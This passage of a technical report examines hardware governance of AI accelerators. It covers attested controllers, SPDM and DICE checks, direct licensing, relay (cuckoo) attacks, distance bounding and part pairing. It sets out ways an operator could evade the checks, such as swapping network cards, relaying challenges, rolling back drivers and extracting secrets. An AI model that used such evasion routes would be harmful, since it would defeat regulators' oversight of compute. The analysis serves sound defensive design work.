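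The percentages show the rough scale of the job rather than how much slower a GPU would run. The H100 reaches that peak only when it multiplies matrices, and AES is a different kind of calculation, so software encryption on the GPU could take considerably more of its computing capacity. A dedicated circuit wouldn't use the GPU's arithmetic capacity, and modern NICs already have encryption circuits and handle up to 100 gigabytes a second. The H100 itself has such a circuit for PCIe, though NVIDIA's implementation adds some delay.

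If full encryption is still too expensive, Petrie and Aarne suggest authenticating a secret, random selection of data blocks. If the recipient checks 1% of blocks, an outsider who inserts 1,000 forged ones has about a 0.004% chance of escaping detection. This would make it hard to feed another cluster's gradients into a pod, but it would not stop anyone from reading data leaving the pod.

### Giving the accelerator another network card

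Encryption makes the choice of switch unimportant only for traffic that passes through a governed NIC. If the operator replaces that NIC with an ordinary one, the accelerator sends the replacement the same unencrypted data it would have sent the governed card. Governed cards elsewhere will not exchange data with the replacement, but an operator can avoid this obstacle by replacing every card.

In a cluster of 1,000 eight-GPU servers, the operator would have to replace 8,000 governed NICs. At 15 minutes each, this would take technicians 2,000 hours, or about one person's working year. The operator would also have to buy the new cards, which cost far less than the GPUs. An outside authority might notice that 8,000 governed NICs had stopped sending approval requests, which could deter a covert adversary. The operator could avoid this warning by leaving the governed cards in place to report a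 small cluster while other cards carried the rest of the traffic.

A NIC interlock alone therefore does not bind a current accelerator. Petrie and Aarne's complete design relies on the enclosure to keep the governed NIC and the accelerator together, with a tamper response that disables the accelerator if someone breaks in. Without an enclosure, the accelerator would have to work only with a NIC that could authenticate itself. The H100's PCIe encryption circuit could be useful for this, but it protects data between the GPU and a trusted host processor and does not make the GPU require a particular NIC.

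## Making the accelerator demand an attested controller

An operator can replace a governed network card with an ordinary one because the accelerator will send its data to either. Firmware in the accelerator could prevent this by refusing to do useful work until the controller proves its identity and what firmware it is running. Here, "gate" means the part of the accelerator that makes this check. A gate makes the controller a secret dependency, because an operator who builds a substitute board still lacks the key needed to pass the check.

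A gate relies on two things that already exist: a key that only approved controller firmware can use, and a standard way to ask for proof.

### A key that changes with the firmware

A controller could keep a private key in its memory, but altered firmware might then read the key and use it. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the industry's Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by calculating the key afresh at every start:

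1. The manufacturer builds a different random secret into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, permanent code computes a hash of the first firmware that anyone can change.
3. The permanent code combines the two: derived secret = HMAC(built-in secret, hash of first firmware).
4. It blocks access to the built-in secret until the next restart and hands the derived secret to the firmware, which generates its key pair from it.

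HMAC is a keyed hash function whose output can't be used to recover the secret. The same firmware always produces the same key pair, but changing one bit of the firmware produces an unrelated pair. The altered firmware cannot calculate the original pair because it never has access to the built-in secret.

Firmware with several stages repeats the process. The first stage measures the second, mixes the result into the secret it passes on, and signs a certificate containing the second stage's key and measurement. An altered second stage still receives a working key and a genuine certificate, but the certificate records the measurement of the altered code. The gate must therefore check the measurement as well as the signature, or it would accept the altered stage.

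The accelerator also has to accept any controller key with a suitable certificate. If it accepted only one stored key, a routine security update would change the controller's key and stop the machine.

NVIDIA's GPUs use a variant of this scheme. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) reconstructs it from NVIDIA's drivers, patents and public statements. Each GPU has a permanent identity key, which NVIDIA fuses into the chip, and an attestation key derived from a fused secret and measurements of the firmware. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key. A firmware update therefore changes the attestation key, which signs reports, but not the GPU's identity. NVIDIA also includes DICE in its glossary for network device attestation.

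Like secure boot, DICE does not detect an attacker who takes over a program after start-up. A controller with little code and few outside connections is therefore a better candidate than a BMC that runs a web server.

### The SPDM exchange

SPDM supplies the questions and answers. One part, the requester, asks, and the other, the responder, replies. If the GPU is the requester and the controller is the responder, the exchange has seven steps:

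1. **Version.** The GPU asks which versions of SPDM the controller supports, and they settle on a common one.
2. **Capabilities.** They exchange lists of the optional functions they support. A gate would reject a controller that could not sign its measurements.
3. **Algorithms.** The GPU lists the cryptographic algorithms it supports and the controller chooses among them.
4. **Certificates.** The GPU first asks for short digests of the controller's certificates. Unless it already has matching copies, it fetches the full chain and checks each signature, back to a key it trusts.
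5. **Challenge.** The GPU sends a random number. The controller signs it together with a record of the messages so far. If someone on the wire altered an earlier message to force a weaker algorithm, the two parts' records would differ and the check would fail.
6. **Measurements.** The GPU requests the hashes of the controller's firmware and settings, with a signature.
7. **Session.** The two parts calculate fresh shared keys, without sending them over the wire, and use them to protect later messages.

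Alves, Albertini and Simplicio timed these steps in *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023). They emulated a simple random-number device on a desktop computer with a 3.8 GHz Intel processor and ran each step 100 times.

| Step | Time for the requester |
|---|---|
| Version, capabilities and algorithms | Under 1 ms per message |
| Certificates | 17.4 ms |
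| Challenge | About the same as measurements |
| Measurements, fetched together | 7.9 ms |
| Key exchange | 13.5 ms |
| Key exchange with a secret already installed in both parts | 1.0 ms |

The certificate-based start-up took about 66 milliseconds. Most of that time was spent creating and checking signatures and calculating keys, which a small management chip would do more slowly. The responder spent a total of about 17 milliseconds on the challenge, measurements and key exchange. At that speed, a controller would need about 0.14 seconds to answer eight GPUs in turn, or seven seconds with a processor 50 times slower. Either delay is tolerable when a server starts.

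In the exchange above, only the controller proves its identity. In mutual authentication, both the controller and the GPU prove theirs. A gate needs mutual authentication if the GPU remains the responder, as it is in current products, or if the controller must verify which GPU it supervises.

SPDM has had two forms of mutual authentication. In the older, basic form, the responder answers the requester's challenge and then issues its own. Because a responder cannot send requests, the requester has to check whether a challenge is waiting, and the responder includes it in the reply. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (de Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues, 2026) reports that SPDM now deprecates this form. Since version 1.2, the specification has recommended session-based mutual authentication, in which both parts prove their identities while agreeing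 on session keys. The final messages tie those keys to both identities, so a substitute that takes over the wires afterwards cannot continue the session.

### Today the server checks the GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs already use SPDM for confidential computing, which protects a cloud customer's data from the company that owns the server. The customer's work runs in a virtual machine whose memory the main processor encrypts. Before the virtual machine sends secrets to a GPU, software inside it checks that the GPU is genuine. NVIDIA's driver is the SPDM requester and the GPU is the responder, whereas a gate needs the GPU to check the controller.

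Gu and colleagues traced the attestation process on an H100. The verifier, a program in the customer's virtual machine, assembles a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the last of these, NVIDIA's root certificate, with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver. It then checks with an NVIDIA online service whether any certificate has been revoked. It fetches the GPU's signed report, which has 64 records, and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to a "ready" state. According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the process for a single GPU is the same in the Blackwell generation.

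*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, may run only after attestation succeeds. According to NVIDIA's release notes for the H100's generation, the driver enforces this restriction. It accepts no work until the attestation software sets a "GPU-Ready" bit, but a user can also set the bit manually, and a developer mode sets it automatically. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, if someone clears the bit after attestation, the driver fails to load until the virtual machine restarts.

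This is adequate for a customer who wants to avoid trusting a fake GPU and has no reason to cheat. But in a governed data centre, the operator would control the software that makes the check, and could set the bit manually or leave confidential computing switched off.

### No documented GPU refuses to work without its controller

NVIDIA comes closest with Protected PCIe, a confidential mode for Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitch chips. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes a verification tool that checks the GPUs, then the switches, then whether they are connected as expected. The tool sets the GPUs' ready state only after these checks pass, so a switch that fails attestation can keep the GPUs from starting work.

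But a user runs that tool and can give it evidence from a file instead of collecting it from the devices. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* says that setting the ready state requires root privileges, meaning full administrator rights. An operator with those rights could presumably set it without a successful check, which NVIDIA's release notes allow for a single GPU.

NVIDIA's network parts can also prove their identity, but the GPU does none of the checking. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers the sixth-generation NVLink switch, three generations of ConnectX NICs and the BlueField-3 DPU. It defines attestation as a host or platform verifying a device. NVIDIA also describes a verifier that checks the management computer in a switch tray by requesting a signed report from the tray's TPM. According to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*,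 an administrator can request a DPU's certificates over the management network.

Encryption between GPUs makes them partly dependent on each other. Hopper leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits and loses little speed. Two GPUs need shared keys to exchange encrypted data, so a device on the link without those keys cannot take part. But a Blackwell GPU can also work alone in confidential mode, so it does not need an attested peer to compute.

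The Rubin generation extends confidential computing to a whole rack, which NVIDIA calls the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026), the BlueField-4 DPU also provides a single control point for setting up and isolating large AI systems. This control point would work well with a gate, but even if the DPU controls the GPUs while it is present, they may keep running when someone removes it.

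None of these documents describes a GPU that will not compute until a NIC, switch or management controller proves its identity. Much of the GPU's firmware is closed, so an undocumented check is possible, but a designer could not rely on one. NVIDIA's own engineers treat the subject as unfinished. Nertney and Gilson (2026), in the summary of a June 2026 talk, listed binding separate components into trusted subsystems among the challenges they had encountered in developing attestation.

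### The reverse check

In the following outline, the accelerator performs the check. In the restricted state, it can exchange messages with the controller and install updates, but cannot run the operator's programs.

```
Stored in the accelerator:
    anchor        public key of whoever certifies controllers
    min_version   oldest acceptable list of approved firmware
    interval      how long one successful check lasts

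At start-up:
    restrict the accelerator

Every quarter of the interval:
    nonce  = new random number
    list   = signed list of approved controller firmware
    answer = controller's certificates, and its measurements
             signed together with nonce

    if  the certificates lead back to anchor
    and the list has a valid signature
    and the list is no older than min_version
    and the list does not revoke any of the certificates
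    and the controller's signature covers nonce
    and every measurement is on the list:
        lift the restriction until now + interval

Whenever the permitted time runs out:
    stop running programs and restrict the accelerator
```

The anchor determines who can approve a controller. If it is NVIDIA's key, only NVIDIA can certify controllers, which is simple but gives a regulator no say. A regulator's key could cover products from several manufacturers. Rival states might want two anchors and require a certificate from each, so that neither state could approve a controller alone. Anyone who obtained an anchor's private key through a leak could certify counterfeits, so the designer also needs a plan for replacing the anchor.

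The approved firmware belongs in a separate signed list, because if the list were in the gate's own code, every BMC update would also require a GPU update. NVIDIA already publishes signed reference measurements for its GPUs and network parts, and a regulator could issue a list of only the governed releases in the same format. The list can also include revoked certificates, since a GPU in an isolated data centre cannot check for them online. The operator has to deliver the list and may prefer to keep supplying an old one. The minimum version prevents this only if the operator cannot lower it, so it has to be stored in fuses or similar one-way memory.

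The random number must come from a generator inside the accelerator. If the host supplied it, the operator could repeat an earlier number and replay the controller's old answer.

The interval limits what the operator gains by removing the controller. With an interval of ten minutes, 8,000 GPUs could do at most 1,333 GPU-hours of work after their last successful check. The gate would send a challenge every two and a half minutes, so a few lost messages would not stop a training job, and a BMC would usually have time to restart after an update. At the speed Alves and colleagues measured, a full exchange would take only 0.04% of that time. The GPU's security processor could probably handle it while the other circuits kept computing.

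Between full checks, the gate could rely on SPDM's heartbeat, a short message that keeps a session open. A heartbeat shows only that the controller still has the session keys. That is enough if the controller loses those keys when it restarts, because new firmware would then have to go through the whole exchange.

The gate's timer is separate from the regulator's limit on how long a controller may stay out of contact. If the controller has been out of contact with the regulator for too long, it can stop answering the gate, and the GPUs will stop after one more interval. Cutting the wire between the controller and the gate doesn't help an operator, because the gate fails closed. The timer must not depend on the reference clock that the server supplies, or the operator could stretch the ten minutes by slowing the clock.

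The gate must stop programs that are already running as well as refuse new ones. Otherwise, an operator could start a program before removing the controller and write it to keep fetching work from memory for weeks. The gate might give a few minutes' warning so that an honest operator can save a training job. A milder gate could reduce the clock speed or turn off the links to other GPUs. Slowing the accelerator to a tenth of its speed does less damage when a controller fails by accident, but an evader with 8,000 GPUs would still have the equivalent of 800.

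The host must also be unable to change the gate's decision. In ordinary operation, an administrator can read and alter the H100's control registers, which hold the settings that direct its circuits, but confidential mode adds a firewall. Gu and colleagues read all 16 megabytes of the register space in steps of four bytes and found that the share returning a non-zero value fell from 7.94% to 0.02% when the firewall was on. NVIDIA has not explained the purpose of the 1,042 fields that remained. The gate's state would have to be behind such a firewall whether or not the operator chose confidential mode.

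### A computer that rejects unauthorised devices

De Freitas and colleagues have built the nearest working example, although it relies on the computer's main firmware, rather than the accelerator, to refuse devices. This firmware, called UEFI, prepares the machine and then starts the operating system. In the prototype, it sends SPDM challenges to every PCIe and USB device it finds and does not initialise any device that fails. The whole system ran in emulation, and its devices included a graphics processor, a network card and a solid-state drive.

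To test a refusal, the researchers altered the certificate that the firmware expected, so that no device could pass. The operating system did not start because the drive holding it stayed unavailable. The researchers also started the working system 10,000 times with SPDM and 10,000 times without it. SPDM increased the average number of processor instructions by 13%, from 10.2 to 11.5 billion, and the number of processor cycles by 8%, which added about 0.3 seconds of processor time at the processor's top speed.

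The block applies only during start-up, so the operating system can later initialise a device that the firmware rejected. The researchers excluded this problem from their study. An accelerator's gate would be just as easy to bypass if it checked the controller at start-up and then left enforcement to the driver.

The emulated devices also authenticated the firmware, which is the check a gate requires. But no test used firmware that the devices should have rejected, so the tests do not show that a device would refuse to work for an unapproved host. The prototype also gave all its PCIe and USB devices the same certificate and read the firmware's private key from its stored settings. A product would need a separate identity for each device and better protection for the key, and DICE could provide both.

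### The gate needs the chip designer's help

A gate puts the decisive part of off-chip enforcement back on the die. The gate is in firmware that only NVIDIA, the accelerator's manufacturer, can sign, so a regulator cannot add one without NVIDIA's cooperation.

The gate may not require new silicon, however. In the H100, a small security processor checks the first stage of firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU's resources, and that stage checks the next before starting it. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA supplies both stages with its driver and that the host loads them when it initialises the GPU. NVIDIA might therefore be able to deliver the gate in an ordinary driver update.

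Support for answering attestation requests is further advanced than support for making them from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists NICs, DPUs and switches that accept SPDM messages over MCTP, and the H100's security processor already receives messages over MCTP from the driver. The network devices use SPDM 1.1, which predates the advice to prefer session-based mutual authentication. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Messages using SPDM*, support for encrypted SPDM messages is available only on request. The larger gap is in the GPU, which would need firmware that sends attestation requests and a route to the controller that does not depend on trusting the driver.

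Delivery through the driver also lets an H100 operator avoid the gate by keeping the older driver, whose firmware has a valid signature but no gate. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software rollback among the attacks that confidential mode must resist, but they do not explain how the GPU would reject old firmware. A cloud customer can read the version in the attestation report and refuse to continue if it is too old, but a governed operator would continue anyway. The GPU itself must therefore enforce a minimum version from one-way memory.

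To raise that minimum on accelerators already in service, the operator must install the update at least once. An inspector could watch the installation and then request an attestation report to confirm the new version. A regulator could do that for declared data centres, but not for GPUs whose location is unknown. NVIDIA could set the minimum on new accelerators before they leave the factory. A gate is therefore much more practical for new accelerators than for those already in service, which removes part of the original case for enforcement off the die.

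Physical attacks also remain possible. Gu and colleagues and NVIDIA's white paper both say that confidential computing is not meant to resist sophisticated ones. An operator who could disturb the GPU's voltage at the right moment might make the gate accept a bad signature. The attack would have to work on each GPU, and perhaps again at every recheck, which is much harder than replacing a card.

### Why not license the accelerator directly?

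A GPU that can check a controller's certificate can also check a licence. The regulator could then send permission straight to the GPU and leave out the controller. An operating licence of this kind could work as follows:

1. The GPU produces a signed request with its identity, a fresh random number and the amount left on its current allowance.
2. The regulator signs a licence that repeats the identity and the random number and grants, for example, 720 hours of operation.
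3. The GPU checks the signature. The identity prevents the operator from using the licence on another GPU, and the random number prevents anyone from loading it twice.
4. The GPU counts down the allowance as it runs and restricts itself when nothing is left.

The request and the licence are small files, so a technician could carry them in and out of an isolated data centre once a month. The GPU would have to store its remaining allowance in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off and that the operator cannot reset. Without such memory, it would need a new licence at every restart.

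Direct licensing needs much the same equipment on the die as a gate: a trusted public key, a signature check, a random-number generator, a timer and rollback protection. It does not need a controller, a list of approved controller firmware or a working connection between the controller and the GPU. An attack that defeats the licence check inside the GPU would probably defeat a gate too, but the flaws in AMI's and Supermicro's BMC firmware would not affect a licence that the GPU checked itself. If the only aim is to make permission expire, the objection is right, and a control module that holds the licence is an unnecessary part that an operator could attack.

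One argument for keeping the controller is that publishing its design could make it easier to trust. Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's confidential computing as proprietary, complex and difficult to inspect. The gate could contain one short, fixed rule, to work only with a certified controller, and the controller could hold the rules that governments might want to examine or revise. This has some value if the rules are complicated. But the states involved would still have to trust the gate, and a regulator can change simple limits whenever it renews a licence.

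The better reason is that some controllers observe things the GPU cannot.

| Controller | What it observes independently of the GPU | Case for a gate |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | The server's total power and condition; its readings for each GPU come from the GPU | Weak |
| NIC | Which outside devices exchange data with the server, and how much | Strong for a limit on cluster size |
| Switch | Traffic among the devices connected to it | Strong, but one switch cannot count a whole cluster |
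| External power meter | Electricity use, even if the GPU's own readings are false | Moderate |
| Sensor in an enclosure | Whether someone has opened it | Strong |

The BMC is the weakest candidate, even though it already monitors the server. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode gives the BMC only anonymous information about the card's health, so the BMC would receive the least information about the workloads that operators protect most. A power meter is most useful when someone has tampered with the GPU's firmware, but tampered firmware might also ignore the gate, so the meter's readings may be more useful to an inspector.

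For a NIC, a licence and a gate can work together. A regulator might license a GPU to run only in clusters of up to 64 accelerators. At each check, the NIC would sign the GPU's random number together with a count of the accelerators in the cluster, obtained from the authority that approves connections. The GPU would restrict itself if the count exceeded 64 or no answer came. It would therefore check the cluster size the NIC reported as well as whether the NIC was genuine.

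This would still fail if the governed NIC answered every challenge while an ordinary card carried the traffic. To prevent that, the GPU would have to encrypt data for other servers with keys it shared only with the attested NIC. The H100 can already encrypt what it sends over PCIe, but it shares those keys with the driver, so software on the host could decrypt the data and pass it to any card. The GPU would also need some assurance that the NIC was in the same server, since a genuine NIC elsewhere could answer the challenges through a relay.

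## Checking that the attested controller is the one beside the chip

A relay could defeat a gate without breaking any cryptography. An operator could move the governed NIC to a workbench, keep it running, and put an ordinary card in the server. When the GPU sent a challenge, software in the server would forward it to the bench, and the governed NIC would sign it. The GPU would receive a fresh, valid signature and a list of approved firmware, but the NIC that produced them would carry none of the GPU's traffic.

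### The cuckoo attack

Parno's *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008) named this problem the cuckoo attack. It considers a user who wants to know whether a computer is safe before typing a secret into it. The computer has a TPM, and a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, but not which computer that TPM is in. Malware on the computer can therefore forward the user's challenge to a TPM the attacker has and return its answer.

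Parno wrote the user's reasoning as six logical rules and found that, under the attack, they proved the same computer both trustworthy and untrustworthy. He blamed the sixth rule, by which the user believes a computer's own claim about which TPM it contains. The user needs better evidence of which TPM that is, such as a secure wire that runs directly to the TPM or a statement from a trusted person. A gate that accepts any approved controller has the same flaw, because it doesn't check that the controller is the one in its own server.

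Cutting the network connection does not solve the problem. As Parno points out, an attacker who possesses a TPM can extract its private key and give the key to the malware, which can then answer without contacting anyone.

*Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) describes this task as two checks. Existence checking establishes that a genuine module answered, and residence checking establishes that the module is in a specific device. The SPDM exchange checks only existence. NVIDIA's GPU attestation has the same limit. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the attestation does not reveal where the machine is.

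Most proposed remedies assume that the attacker controls software but cannot touch the hardware. In *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020), for example, an honest device answers only challenges that arrive on the expected wire. This stops malware from using a distant device, but an operator who owns the server can extend the wire. *simTPM* (2019) notes that an ordinary TPM has a fixed place on its board, so only a sophisticated hardware attack can separate it from the local code that sends it the first measurement. A plug-in control module lacks this protection because it can be unplugged and moved.

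*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem closer to the gate's. A cloud customer receives one signed report from the server's processor and another from its TPM, and a dishonest host could combine reports from two machines. In the design for customers who rent a whole server, the processor's report includes a hash of the TPM's signing key, and the TPM releases that key only to the expected host software. If a report comes from the wrong TPM, its key won't match the hash. Rezabek and colleagues trust the cloud company not to tamper with its own hardware because discovery would ruin its reputation, but a governed data centre has to guard against tampering by the hardware's owner.

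### How far away a signature could come from

If the accelerator cannot trust the wires, it might time the answer. Nothing travels faster than light, so a prompt reply must come from nearby. Light covers about 300 metres in a microsecond, or 150 metres out and back:

hidden distance = speed of light × uncertain time ÷ 2

The uncertain time is the part of the delay that the accelerator cannot attribute confidently to the controller's own processing.

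| Uncertain time | Hidden distance |
|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | 15 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |
| 0.5 seconds | 75,000 kilometres |

Signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so a relay over fibre could cover only about 100 kilometres in the third case, though that is still far enough to put the controller in another city.

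A slow signature is a problem because the time it takes varies, and the operator may be able to shorten it. If the time were always exactly the same, the accelerator could subtract it. If a signature normally takes eight milliseconds, running the controller's clock 1% fast saves 80 microseconds, enough to hide a distance of 12 kilometres. The problem is worse with TPMs. Parno found that their signatures took half a second or more and varied considerably, and he judged timing infeasible. TPMs have not become much faster since. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, cites about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a hardware TPM.

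Fink, Sherman and colleagues (2011), in *Catching the Cuckoo*, tried to overcome the variation by averaging. In their scenario, the attacker replaces a public kiosk with an impostor and keeps the real one to answer challenges. They timed runs of 200 requests to the TPM in a Dell desktop computer, each run lasting about 149 seconds. Within the largest cluster of results, the times varied so little that the test could detect a relay that added more than about 0.8 milliseconds to a run. That is four microseconds per request, enough for a signal at the speed of light to reach a TPM about 600 metres away and return.

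Fink and colleagues calculated that the attacker would need a link of 14.8 gigabits a second to carry the messages quickly enough. A cable that fast would look suspicious behind a kiosk, but not in a data centre, where a single modern NIC can handle 800 gigabits a second. The researchers also thought the test was likely to reject machines that were not under attack, because its results fell into clusters four milliseconds apart, five times the margin it allowed. They timed the TPM separately from the smart card that would check it, and never tested the complete route.

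### Separating the fast exchange from the slow cryptography

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, had already found a better method, which keeps the signature out of the timed part. With the accelerator as verifier, it would have three phases:

1. **Slow preparation.** The controller chooses a string of secret random bits. It sends the accelerator a commitment, a value that fixes the choice without revealing it.
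2. **Fast exchange.** The accelerator sends one random bit. The controller combines it with the next secret bit, flipping it if the secret bit is 1, and returns the result at once. The accelerator times the reply, and the two parts repeat this for every bit in the string.
3. **Slow finish.** The controller reveals its secret bits and signs a record of every bit it sent and received. The accelerator checks the commitment, the record and the signature.

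The fast reply needs only a simple logic circuit, so its timing can be very predictable. The signature can be slow, because it only has to show afterwards which device sent the replies.

A relay to a distant controller cannot wait for the answer to each bit. It can guess the reply, or it can send the controller a guessed challenge in advance. If the guessed challenge is wrong, the controller signs a record that differs from the accelerator's. Either guess has an even chance of being right, so the relay's chance of escaping detection over 32 rounds is about one in 4.3 billion.

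Distance bounding needs a better connection than servers now provide for management. At 400 kilobits a second, a common speed for I2C, a single bit takes 2.5 microseconds to send, which is long enough for light to travel 375 metres and back. The method would need a dedicated wire and a small timing circuit in both chips. NVIDIA might be able to add a gate to existing GPUs through a driver update, but it could not add that circuit.

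Even with perfect timing, a controller in the next slot of a rack would be hard to rule out, because it may be less than half a metre away and the accelerator would have to distinguish delays of about three nanoseconds. Distance bounding therefore works well against a controller in another building but poorly against one in the same rack, and an operator with 1,000 governed servers has plenty of genuine controllers close by. HDCP, the copy protection used on video links, also has a timed locality check, but a gate's designer needs to know which controller answered as well as how near it was.

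### One controller for 8,000 accelerators

A relay becomes much more attractive if one controller can answer challenges from many accelerators. In the gate outlined earlier, each GPU sends a challenge every two and a half minutes. At the speed Alves and colleagues measured, a controller needs about 17 milliseconds to answer each challenge, so it could serve about 8,800 GPUs. The operator of a cluster of 1,000 eight-GPU servers could therefore remove all but one of its controllers. If the controller's processor were 50 times slower, it could still serve 176 GPUs, and the operator would need 46 controllers.

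A one-to-one pair identity prevents this. The accelerator stores the identity of its controller and refuses all others, and the controller stores the identities of the accelerators in its server and answers only those. Both records are necessary because if only the accelerators stored identities, the operator might be able to register the same controller with all of them.

The records should use permanent identities, because keys that depend on firmware change with every update. Sakurai's *TEE Anchor* uses permanent identities for a related purpose. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique number of each processor it owns, and a customer compares that number with the one in the processor's attestation report. A genuine report from a different machine fails the comparison. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds. Of the two identities to be paired,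 the accelerator's already exists, since Gu and colleagues describe a unique identity key in every NVIDIA GPU.

*TEE Anchor* defeats relays because the processor that signs the report also runs the customer's program. In a gate, however, the GPU runs the program and the controller signs the report. A matching identity shows that the right controller answered, but the operator may have moved it to a bench away from the GPU, like Fink and colleagues' captive kiosk. The check also depends on someone honestly registering which controller belongs with which GPU. Parno considered certificates that assign each TPM to a particular machine, but objected that they only pass the problem to whoever issues them. That objection is weaker when the server manufacturer registers the pair at the factory, because it has both parts there.

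With pairing, the operator has to keep 1,000 captive controllers running instead of one. Whether that is worth the trouble to the operator depends on what the controller does. A control module that counts down a licence works equally well on a bench, so the operator gains nothing by moving it there. But no traffic passes through a NIC on a bench, and an enclosure sensor there cannot detect someone opening the server.

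### Keeping a session open

An operator might also remove or replace the controller after it passes its check. A continuous SPDM session exposes this, because a substitute lacks the session keys and the accelerator restricts itself when the messages stop.

Confidential computing already makes some functions depend on such keys. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys protecting its link to the main processor only after the attestation chain validates. Petrie and Aarne suggest a looser arrangement: each accelerator frequently sends an "all OK" signal, and people investigate any that fails to send it. That could deter a covert adversary, but an overt one would keep computing while the investigators travelled.

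A session does not show where its other end is, because a relay present from the start can forward encrypted messages without reading them. But if an inspector sees the controller in place when the session begins, an unbroken session is some evidence that nobody has unplugged it since. A skilled technician might still manage to add a relay between two messages, and the evidence lasts only until the server restarts, which may happen soon in a large cluster.

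### Giving the accelerator something it needs

In a functional dependence, the controller proves its identity and also supplies something the accelerator needs to work. Petrie and Aarne discuss one involving an enclosure whose physical characteristics generate a secret key. Opening the enclosure alters those characteristics and destroys the key. This stops the accelerator only if the key protects data that the accelerator cannot operate without. Petrie and Aarne suggest its firmware or its "tuned coefficients", which are settings it needs to run properly.

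They also give the main objection, which is that a sophisticated adversary would need to get the firmware only once to unlock all its devices, and that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The objection applies equally to a controller that holds the firmware's decryption key. Secure boot would not help, because the leaked firmware has a valid manufacturer's signature, so every accelerator of that model would accept it.

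The withheld item should therefore differ from chip to chip. One design would split a key between the two parts. The accelerator has a built-in secret A, its controller has a secret B, and the accelerator calculates

start-up key = HMAC(A, B)

The accelerator accepts only firmware encrypted with its own start-up key. A controller from another server supplies the wrong B, so decryption fails. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a similar test to detect relays between computers. Two protected programs derive the same key only if they run on the same machine, so a random number encrypted on one machine can't be decrypted on another. Those programs can both use their machine's secret, but a GPU and a controller are separate chips, so somebody has to give them matching secrets when pairing them.

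| What the controller withholds | What one leak frees |
|---|---|
| Firmware common to the whole model | Every accelerator of that model |
| Tuned coefficients that differ between chips | One accelerator, or all of them if the tuning procedure leaks |
| A different secret for each accelerator | One accelerator |
| One secret for all the accelerators in a server | Eight accelerators |

The second half of the split key must travel inside an encrypted session, or the operator could record it once and replay it at every start. The accelerator must also reject unencrypted firmware. This check has to be in the permanent start-up code on the die, so the design needs new chips. The manufacturer must not keep a list of the secrets, because leaking it would be as damaging as leaking common firmware.

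Per-chip secrets slow an attack but don't prevent it. According to Rezabek and colleagues, researchers have attacked protected server processors through their memory connections with equipment costing less than $1,000. Suppose extracting the secrets from one controller takes a technician two days. A cluster of 1,000 servers would then take 2,000 working days, or about five months for a team of 20. That much work might deter a company, but a state could do it. Giving each of a server's eight accelerators its own secret adds little protection if one controller stores all eight secrets.

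A secret supplied only at start-up also lets the operator remove the controller once the accelerator is running. A GPU that accepted outside data only when its paired NIC had encrypted it would avoid this, because it would need that NIC throughout any job that used the network. Relaying a signature takes a few kilobytes, but relaying the traffic of eight GPUs at 50 gigabytes a second each would require a second network as fast as the first. Even an operator who built one would gain nothing, because the traffic would still pass through the governed NIC, which could enforce its limit.

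## Pairing parts and allowing repairs: cars, phones and server processors

When a paired GPU or controller breaks, its partner won't work with the replacement until someone pairs the two. If nobody can do that, one dead controller makes eight working GPUs useless, but letting anyone do it could again allow one controller to serve GPUs all over the data centre. A designer therefore has to decide who may approve a new pair and on what evidence.

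Makers of cars, phones and server processors already sell products in which a working part will not operate with unapproved parts or firmware. The closest example to an AI server is Platform Secure Boot (PSB), an AMD feature that locks a processor to one server maker's firmware.

| Product | Part that checks | What it checks | Who can pair again | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car immobilizer | Engine controller | A secret in the key | Anyone with programming equipment that the car accepts | Weak ciphers; thieves later reprogrammed the electronics |
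| iPhone parts pairing | Phone | The identity of the replacement part | Apple, or software it supplies | Honest repairs lost functions, and legislators intervened |
| AMD's PSB | Processor | The server maker's signature on the firmware | Nobody | Any suitable board from the same maker passes; used processors are harder to resell |

### Car keys and engine controllers

An electronic immobilizer stops a car's engine from running without the right key. The key contains a transponder, a small radio chip that takes its power from the car's signal. Many cars used a Texas Instruments model called the Digital Signature Transponder, whose cipher researchers call DST40. It proves its identity in four steps:

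1. The transponder sends the car its identification number.
2. The car sends a 40-bit challenge.
3. The transponder encrypts the challenge with a secret 40-bit key and returns 24 bits of the result.
4. The car makes the same calculation with its own copy of the secret and enables fuel injection if the answers match.

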